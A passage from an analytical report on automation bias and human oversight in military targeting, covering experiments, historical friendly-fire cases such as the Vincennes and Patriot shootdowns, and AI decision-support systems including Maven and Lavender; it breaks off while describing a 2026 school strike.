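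An Australian experiment gave participants much clearer evidence. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to control a remote gun (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 video clips in which an unknown person approached or passed a friendly soldier, and could click a mouse to shoot. The person might hold a rifle, another gun, a camera or a phone. Some clips had no labels, and others had right or wrong labels that imitated those of object-recognition software.

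Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets chose correctly, even though the cadets made many mistakes, especially when the person carried a camera and the cadets should have held fire. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues write in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that this applies to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see.

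Labels may still have an effect. The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate one, and the researchers had told cadets that the labels might be wrong, so some may have decided to ignore them.

An operator has no guide or clear video to settle a moral question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. Afterwards, they chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

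Thirty of the 62 people changed their choice: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The robot was therefore about as influential as the person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original choice. However, no group answered repeatedly without advice, so some changes may have come from being asked again.

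### Soldiers using a copy of a real targeting system

The largest of the military experiments found aversion to the machine rather than deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of an AI decision-support system for targeting. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

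Shereshevsky (2026), one of the study's researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

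This study is much more relevant to targeting than a survey of civilians because the participants belonged to a military and worked with a familiar kind of interface. It is also evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky criticizes legal scholars for often repeating that assumption without evidence, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

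The result concerns willingness to approve strikes, and a person can trust a machine less than a colleague while still trusting both too much. If half the proposed targets were wrong, and participants approved 80 per cent of the proposals from officers and 70 per cent of those from software, they would show an aversion to the software relative to the officers but still approve many wrong strikes. To measure automation bias as defined here, researchers would need to know which proposals were wrong and count how many of them participants approved.

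Other research on serving officers has studied attitudes rather than actions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers may help explain why commanders adopt a system, but are less useful for predicting what a tired officer does when the system's advice conflicts with a radar display.

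### Why accurate systems can make people less watchful

Automation that is nearly always right gives people little practice in catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. One explanation is that checks of accurate automation rarely find an error. Suppose a check takes a minute and reveals any error. A reviewer would find an error every ten minutes on average if the system were wrong once in ten proposals, but only every 200 minutes if it were wrong once in 200. The second reviewer may reasonably begin to think that checking is a waste of effort.

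Even when people check less carefully, fewer mistakes can remain overall if the system is more accurate. Suppose one system makes 10 errors in 100 proposals and a wary reviewer catches half of them, leaving five. A better system makes two errors in 100, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only one error in ten, leaving 1.8 on average.

Relaxed review becomes dangerous when conditions change. If jamming raises the better system's errors to 30 in 100, the relaxed reviewer who still catches one in ten will miss 27, while a reviewer who catches half will miss 15. An operator may come to trust a system over months of good performance, and the enemy has a strong incentive to disrupt that system at the moment of attack.

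*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that deliberately built up trust in this way. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. Both groups could see the mammograms, so access to the original evidence did not by itself protect them from bad suggestions. Experience helped, unlike in Mosier's finding about pilots, but the two studies measured different errors. A specialist may recognise a bad suggestion and still fail to look for a problem when the machine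 makes no suggestion.

The system was simulated, and 30 per cent of its later suggestions were wrong, so the size of the effect may not be the same in hospitals or headquarters. The result is still hard to reconcile with the Australian one unless the difficulty of the judgment matters. People can usually tell a rifle from a camera without training, whereas even specialists disagree about mammograms. Many sensor images are probably between the two in difficulty.

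The order in which a machine presents its results can also influence people. Fingerprint software gives examiners a list of possible matches, ranked by similarity. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the list, and examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. A system that ranks targets may influence analysts in the same way, even if they believe they are judging each target separately.

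Deference may also relieve people of blame. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which a person avoids guilt by sharing the decision with a machine or with the commanders who approved its use. The drone-strike experiments give more support to a simpler explanation, that many participants deferred because they thought the robot was probably right. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their decisions when it disagreed.

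### Time pressure, workload and fatigue

An operator who doesn't have time to check the machine's advice must accept or refuse it unchecked. If 60 proposals arrive in an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, one reviewer can check 20. Even if those checks are perfect, two-thirds of the errors will go unexamined unless the reviewer can guess which proposals need attention.

The experiments give only indirect evidence of how haste or a second task affects deference. In the laboratory drone-strike experiment, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those who reversed it. Haste or a second task could therefore make people more likely to give way by making them less sure of what they saw. That experiment did not vary the time available, though. The West Point experiment did impose time limits,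 but its analysis of wrong advice left out the harder rounds.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. When they were alert, the software did not help them detect or classify targets better. As they became tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, and they did not rely on the software more.

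Tiredness made participants more confident in their false alarms. This could be dangerous in a crew, where colleagues may not question someone who seems confident. It also complicates the argument that machine assistance compensates for an operator's tiredness, because a tired operator may still detect objects as well as before but be worse at knowing which detections to doubt.

### Which remedies have worked in tests

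One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes a person think before accepting advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate first or showing the AI's advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such features reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals.

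But participants in the researchers' own experiments answered first and still reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed. This shows that an initial judgment is not enough protection when the person is unsure. Answering first may still help, but the experiments couldn't test this because no group saw the robot's opinion at the start. The West Point study also lacked such a comparison.

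People can more easily form their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice when they are assessing a single radar track than when software has selected one building from thousands. In the second case, the reviewer would not have looked at the building without the software. A headquarters could still show the reviewer the evidence and ask them to write down what the building is before showing them the machine's score. This would take time, and knowing that the software had chosen the building would already suggest an answer.

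*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that in a simulation of managing uncrewed vehicles, greater transparency, meaning more information about the reasons for the advice, helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. The added information could help by making the advice quicker to verify. Raw sensor data might also help if the operator can interpret it, but the mammogram study shows that having the original image doesn't guarantee that people will judge the advice correctly.

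In the same experiment, showing people how confident the automation was brought no benefit in accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability. This weakens the case for putting a percentage beside every "hostile" label. Earlier experiments had found that alarms with graded levels of likelihood helped people more than simple on-off alarms. Participants in those experiments were also doing another task, and may have relied more on the confidence level because they had less time to check. A confidence score might therefore be most useful to busy operators, although they are also the least able to notice when it is wrong.

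Explanations can increase trust without making people better at finding errors. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed the difference between approval of human and machine intelligence, and *Black Box Warfare* also reports that people evaluated the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps if people distrust the machine without good reason, but a convincing explanation for a wrong recommendation may lead someone to approve a strike they would otherwise have refused. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make users engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

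In the online drone-strike experiment, making the machine less like a person only slightly reduced how often people deferred to it. Participants reversed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid robot and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. Removing a machine's face and voice is therefore unlikely to make people's judgment much more independent.

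Warning people that the system could be wrong had mixed results. Most participants deferred to the drone-strike robot even though its messages included such a warning. The Australian cadets were warned about the labels and may have disregarded even the correct ones. West Point cadets gave less weight to an adviser that was still in testing, while civilians barely responded to the difference. A warning that a system "may make mistakes" doesn't help an operator tell which recommendation to doubt. Saying where the system fails would probably help more, for example that it confuses two types of transmitter when only one antenna receives the signal.

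Another proposal is to insert known false targets during training or routine work and see whether operators catch them. If a system is wrong once in 200 proposals and supervisors plant nine more errors in every 200, an operator will meet an error about once in 20 proposals. Operators then find errors often enough to stay in the habit of checking, and supervisors learn who has stopped. None of the military experiments described here tested this. Operators may learn to recognise the planted errors rather than real ones, or come to distrust a system that is much more accurate than the exercise makes it look. Supervisors would also need to ensure that nobody could fire at a planted target.

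By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that says states should train personnel to understand what these systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with that approach but don't show that training caused the cadets to resist wrong advice. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign similar personnel to different training, then measure how often they accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

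Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat automation bias as a problem of technical design and organisation as well as of individual users. Procedures may require even a well-trained operator to trust a system more than it deserves. The West Point researchers point out that the resulting error would come from the senior officers who set the procedures, and that testing the operator for automation bias would not reveal it.

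## What do past misidentifications show about people and machines?

In an experiment, researchers know exactly when the machine was wrong and who followed it, but the participants know that nobody will die. Inquiries into real shootdowns concern people who often believed they were about to be attacked. But because inquiries start from a disaster, they can't show how often similar crews with the same equipment identified an aircraft correctly.

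### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew mistook for an Iranian F-14 fighter. It was an Iran Air Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and displays and can track many objects at once. In an endorsement included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described what the captain, Will Rogers, faced. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its guns was out of action, and at one point the ship heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots. Intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July. Iran had recently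 moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

The Airbus was in the air for about seven minutes, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of it. It was approaching at five or six miles a minute and did not answer radio warnings. It had taken off 27 minutes late and was three or four miles from the centre of a civilian air corridor 20 miles wide.

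Two false reports made the Airbus look more like a fighter. One concerned IFF, in which transponders can reply in several modes. The Airbus was transmitting Mode III, which both airliners and Iranian military aircraft used. An operator on the Vincennes also received a Mode II reply, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and reported an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, that reply came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Crowe thought this possible. The operator had set the IFF equipment to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and the setting did not follow the Airbus as it flew away unless someone moved it by hand.

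The officer coordinating air defence had a sailor check the airline timetable. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved a change of time zone and the Airbus was late. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label.

The other false report was that the aircraft was descending, as it might to attack. A crew member began reporting this some 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The aircraft was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles.

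### What Aegis showed and what the crew read

Before the inquiry reported, naval officers feared that Aegis would be blamed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the crew was blamed instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* recounts that investigators concluded the sensor data were accurate and the crew had misread the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's recordings show that the aircraft climbed steadily and transmitted Mode III throughout.

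Accurate recordings do not establish what a busy person could read from the screens. An account in Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* attributes the altitude error to a change of track number. Aegis first labelled the Airbus 4474. It then matched the Airbus to a track from another American warship, USS Sides, and adopted the number Sides had given that track, 4131. Aegis gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards a carrier far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending, because the number now referred to the jet.

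If that account is right, the computer followed its rules and the sailor read the screen correctly, but he and the captain were talking about different aircraft. This could explain a single question and answer, but it fits the testimony less well. The crew member recalled reporting a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at nine, which were the distances of the Airbus. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently, and the investigators never reconciled the crew members' belief with the data.

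Crowe cleared Aegis but still recommended changing its displays. The captain had to shift his attention between screens to find vital information, and Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. People had to judge that themselves, using a range set by hand and a number whose meaning could change during a battle.

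Crowe argued that none of the mistakes decided the outcome. He reasoned that without the F-14 label, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe added that an attacker might transmit Mode III as a disguise or fly in a civilian corridor.

This gives too little weight to the signs that the aircraft was civilian. An attacker may transmit Mode III, but an airliner nearly always will. Crowe himself noted that the Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships that April transmitted nothing all day. Suppose one attacker in four would transmit Mode III and nothing else. By Bayes' theorem, that reply alone should cut the odds of an attack to about a quarter of what they were. Even odds would fall to 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that a real attacker would kill 100 sailors on average if the ship held fire. The airliner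 carried 290 people, so counting only lives, Rogers would have needed to be 74 per cent sure that the aircraft was attacking before he fired.

These probabilities are invented, and Rogers did not know how many people were aboard. But the Mode II error could matter a great deal with any similar figures, because it replaced evidence against an attack with evidence for one.

The crew of the Sides judged the same aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired. They were not fighting the gunboats, so the comparison does not prove Rogers negligent, but it makes it hard to accept Crowe's conclusion that there was "no other prudent or responsible course". Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes and held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

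### Pilots who flew close enough to look

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters as Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks were carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel. The pilots shot down both helicopters with missiles, killing all 26 people aboard.

The pilots' IFF queries had produced no steady friendly reply. The Black Hawks also carried external fuel tanks, which made them look somewhat like Hinds in outline. An American radar aircraft was controlling the zone, and one person aboard had cleared the helicopters to enter. According to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), that information never reached the controller on the aircraft who was talking to the F-15s. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed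 to the deaths.

A visual check is supposed to be independent of the radar, and this one was in the sense that the pilots saw the helicopters directly rather than as symbols. But they already believed that no friendly helicopters were there, and a brief look at an ambiguous shape can easily confirm what a pilot expects. The information that would have corrected them was available a few seats away from the person they were talking to.

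### Bombs that hit the right coordinates

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 other people. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away.

The weapon was a JDAM, the satellite-guided bomb in Ekelhof's example of a routine mission, and it flew to the coordinates supplied by the Central Intelligence Agency. Technology and Society attributes the error partly to faulty maps and to a review process that failed to catch it.

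As on that routine mission, a staff had picked and approved the target before the flight, so nobody had to choose it in minutes. A pilot can call off an attack after seeing civilians in the area, for example, but to catch this error the pilot would have needed some reason to doubt that the building below was the one in the file. Even the most attentive pilot would probably not have saved the embassy, but someone checking the address against an independent record might have.

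### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and the pilot of a US Navy jet.

These cases come closest to the usual fear about automated weapons. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at them.

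The wrong label also changed how the crew interpreted other evidence. Because the coalition controlled the sky, an aircraft that did not answer an IFF query was still probably friendly. But a missile has no transponder, so once the crew believed they were looking at one, they expected no reply.

Inquiries found both human and technical faults. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and that the Patriot crew apparently lacked sufficient training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a longer chain of failures involving the displays, software, operating rules and operators' trust in the system. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* cites that review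 and concludes that such systems need rigorous testing and redundant information, but it does not conclude that a human must always perform the last act.

### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The jet was one of several returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew mistook it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the ship launched two missiles. The second narrowly missed another F/A-18.

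The ships had been facing real missiles and drones, and a jet descending towards a carrier somewhat resembles a missile aimed at it. But the carrier's staff knew its jets were coming back. The Navy's investigation describes rushed training, failed equipment and a rapid series of missteps, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that friendly forces may be about to fire on one another, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

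In a statement that Janes quotes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up firmly when they think someone is making a mistake. On the Vincennes, too, an officer had said that the aircraft might be an airliner, but this didn't change anyone's mind.

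Press coverage reposted by Ubiratã Online quotes the investigators' finding that the decisions to shoot "were wrong when measured across the totality of information available" to the captain. It adds that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in the ship's combat centre could not help him regain it. This suggests a failure to combine information the ship already had, although the failed equipment would have made this harder. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials repeatedly called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat.

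The same coverage describes an earlier near miss in February 2024, when a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake. A fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six aviators survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

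Many people first suspected a Patriot battery. Within days, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory and that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) analysed an apparently genuine video showing an F/A-18 and an F-15E close together in the same frame. The weapon was probably a short-range, heat-seeking missile.

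A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, identify it by eye. It is not known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Another former pilot, who had flown the F/A-18, suggested to TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the jets, so he saw "what he wanted to see", but thought even this was barely plausible for three aircraft in a row. Kuwait has accepted responsibility, and both countries have opened investigations.

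The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft reportedly destroyed or damaged in the war by early October, and attributes only these three to friendly fire. On 4 December, an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that Central Command, in a preliminary assessment two days later, blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The pilot is in good condition, and a full investigation continues. It is still unclear whether anything hit the jet.

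American pilots in the strait have to fly close to drones and missiles to stop them, which makes it "hard to tell what's what", an unnamed official said in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026). The official also said near misses were common. If so, people misidentify friendly aircraft far more often than the number of downed aircraft suggests.

### Which cases involved AI

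No published finding attributes any of these misidentifications to AI in the modern sense of a model that learns from data. Technology and Society distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear and repeatable rules to sensor data, from autonomous ones, which generate options and choose among them under uncertainty. It classes Patriot as mainly automated, and the Aegis of 1988 belongs in the same group. New Lines Magazine presented the Kuwait shootdown as a warning about AI but gave no evidence that AI played any part.

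The table sorts the cases by their main error. The Vincennes appears twice because its crew both accepted a false signal and ignored true ones.

| Type of error | Case | What the evidence indicated | What the people firing believed | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True signal rejected | Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft transmitting Mode III | A descending F-14 | Automation |
| True signal rejected | Gettysburg, 2024 | Jets returning to their own carrier | Incoming missiles | Automation; no published finding of AI |
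| False signal accepted | Vincennes, 1988 | A Mode II reply, apparently from another aircraft | An F-14 | Automation |
| False signal accepted | Patriot, 2003 | Software labels that said "missile" | Incoming missiles | Automation |
| Eyes mistaken | Black Hawks, 1994 | Two helicopters in plain view | Iraqi Hinds | Human sight, after radar and IFF |
| Eyes mistaken (provisional) | Kuwait, 2026 | F-15Es, apparently within sight | Unknown | No published finding of AI |
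| False data upstream | Chinese embassy, 1999 | Coordinates of the wrong building | A supply warehouse | Satellite-guided bomb |
| Not yet known | F-16, December 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

A remedy for one type of error may do nothing for another. A better classifier might have kept aircraft from appearing as missiles on the Patriot crews' screens, but it would not have corrected the map of Belgrade. A rule requiring pilots to look before firing would have helped the Tornado's crew if a fighter had been available to inspect their aircraft, but in 1994 the pilots did look and misidentified what they saw.

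### Has control over air defence become meaningless?

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use, show that autonomy has already weakened human control over force. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied failures in detail, including the Vincennes case, the Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020.

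They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular engagement, operators may be unable to deliberate because the system is too fast, its tasks are too complex and the demands on them are too great. Over decades, operators have also been left with less to decide as militaries have handed more tasks to machines. Operators have moved from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it, and their remaining role is "minimal but impossibly complex". They do little until something goes wrong, and then have seconds to understand what the system has been doing.

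Bode and Watts also worry about what governments come to regard as normal. Before diplomats began to debate meaningful human control, militaries had spent decades settling in practice how small the operator's role could be. Experts recognised the problems and changed some operating practices, but nobody seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. The aftermath of the Vincennes fits this description. Crowe recommended better displays and firmer procedures, and cleared the crew.

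Bode and Watts argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and can scrutinise the machine's output without trusting it too much. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want these conditions written into international law, and they warn that training is necessary but not enough to meet them.

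The Patriot cases support the argument most strongly. The decisive error came from software, and the operators had little time or independent information to catch it. An operator who accepts a label under those conditions provides formal approval more than judgment, and automation bias only partly explains why.

The Vincennes is weaker evidence for it. The IFF setting is a good example of a weakness that operators needed to understand. But a person, not Aegis, identified the Airbus as an F-14, despite recorded data to the contrary. The speed of Aegis didn't cause the shortage of time either. Crowe argued that its long-range radar normally gives a crew more time, and that this crew lost that advantage because the airfield was so close. Bode and Watts could answer that a navy chose to put the ship there and to rely on its crew to sort airliners from attackers within minutes. But that criticism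 concerns how commanders used the system, and would also apply to a ship with a simpler radar.

The Black Hawk and embassy cases are more direct evidence against blaming automation. The F-15 pilots had an active role and could see their targets. In Belgrade, people had plenty of time to choose the building. If the early accounts of Kuwait are right, a pilot within sight of three friendly jets fired at them one after another. Yet all of these people probably lacked one of Bode and Watts's conditions, an adequate understanding of the situation. The conditions are therefore more useful than the diagnosis that automation is to blame, because they describe what anyone needs to identify a target well, and automation is only one reason people lack it.

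The method is also limited because Bode and Watts chose their detailed cases for having ended in disaster, and a catalogue of features lists what systems can do, not how often operators overrule them. Showing that control has become less meaningful over time would require comparing how often operators caught errors before and after militaries added automation. Navies and armies hold some of the necessary records, including reports of near misses, but seldom publish them.

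Human errors also do not prove that a machine would have done better. A program on the Vincennes would have spared the Airbus if it fired only at descending aircraft whose tracks were correctly matched to a military transponder reply. If it instead fired at anything that approached from a military airfield and did not answer warnings, it would have shot the Airbus down, probably sooner than Rogers did. People would have had to choose between those rules before the ship sailed, without knowing which aircraft would take off from Bandar Abbas.

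## What is left to judge when AI has already chosen the target?

In most of those cases, the crew had to identify an object that was already in front of them. An operator using an AI decision-support system may first learn of a building, vehicle or person when the system proposes it as a target.

Armies began to replace individual judgment with procedure long before AI. *Kill Chain*, an essay on military bureaucracy, dates this to the 1760s, when French artillery reformers replaced gunners' experienced judgment with ballistic tables and standard firing procedures. During the Vietnam War, American forces used computers to process data from sensors in the jungles of Laos. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project mildly successful at best and notes that the enemy could easily spoof it.

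### How software produces a list of targets

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. Newer systems learn patterns from data. One of these, MetaConstellation, made by the data-analysis company Palantir, combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. It uses image-recognition models to find vehicles, structures and changes in the terrain, and language models to extract information about people, places and intentions from text, including intercepted messages. Users can type questions in ordinary English and set rules that trigger alerts. Some of this description rests on Palantir's own claims, which Wood and colleagues think journalists often repeat without scrutiny.

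To turn such detections into a target list, a system must link each one to a known place or person, for example a building that a database records as a naval headquarters. It then scores and sorts the candidates. A simple score might multiply a target's military value by the probability that the identification is correct. A headquarters worth 100 points with a 60 per cent chance of being correctly identified would score 60, while a truck worth 20 points with a 95 per cent chance would score 19. The headquarters ranks far above the truck although its identification is much less certain, so an approver who reads a high rank as confidence in the identification will be misled.

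Searching a whole country also makes the problem of rare targets worse. Suppose 500 of 100,000 buildings are military, and a program recognises 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one civilian building in 200. That false alarm rate is a tenth of the rate in the earlier example of an air patrol. The program will still flag about 498 civilian buildings alongside 475 military ones. More than half the buildings on the list are civilian, and the reviewers have to find them.

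### What the approver sees

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. Google, an early partner, withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over. Every US combatant command now uses the resulting software, the Maven Smart System, as the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026).

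Manson, who wrote a history of the project, calls the display "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). It is a map with white dots, and for each dot it gives the coordinates, the elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a March 2026 Palantir video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders. Stanley said that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

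A dot and a description may not show an approver how old the evidence is, which conflicting reports the software set aside, how strong the evidence had to be for a target to appear, or whether another database holds a correction. The approver also doesn't see the candidates that fell below the threshold. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a hypothetical commander looking at a screen full of structures and heat signatures, with aircraft minutes from running out of fuel, when an AI highlights a single building. The commander could still choose another building, but the highlight gives a reason to consider only that one.

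### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

American forces used Maven heavily against Iran in 2026. Sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, writes that Maven, running Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. Anthropic was then in a legal battle with the Pentagon after insisting on some limits on military use of its technology.

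Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". These statements are compatible with the press accounts, because software can determine which buildings a commander considers while the commander decides which to strike. None of the accounts describes how a particular target moved through the system, so it is unclear how much of the evidence Claude had interpreted before a person looked at it.

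### The twenty seconds reported for Lavender

The best-known claim about approval times comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender before authorising a strike. Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed the officer and five others for an investigation published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

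The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Records of which files analysts opened, and for how long, could settle much of this dispute, but none are public.

At the reported pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At five minutes a name, the same work would take 385 shifts.

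The pace of approval may have mattered less than the errors that commanders had already decided to accept. According to Abraham's sources, the army adopted Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, and that the military often estimated how many civilians were in a building from phone use in the wider neighbourhood. Spending more time on each name might have removed some of the wrong ones, but officers would still have been allowed to put the same number of bystanders at risk.

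### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound.

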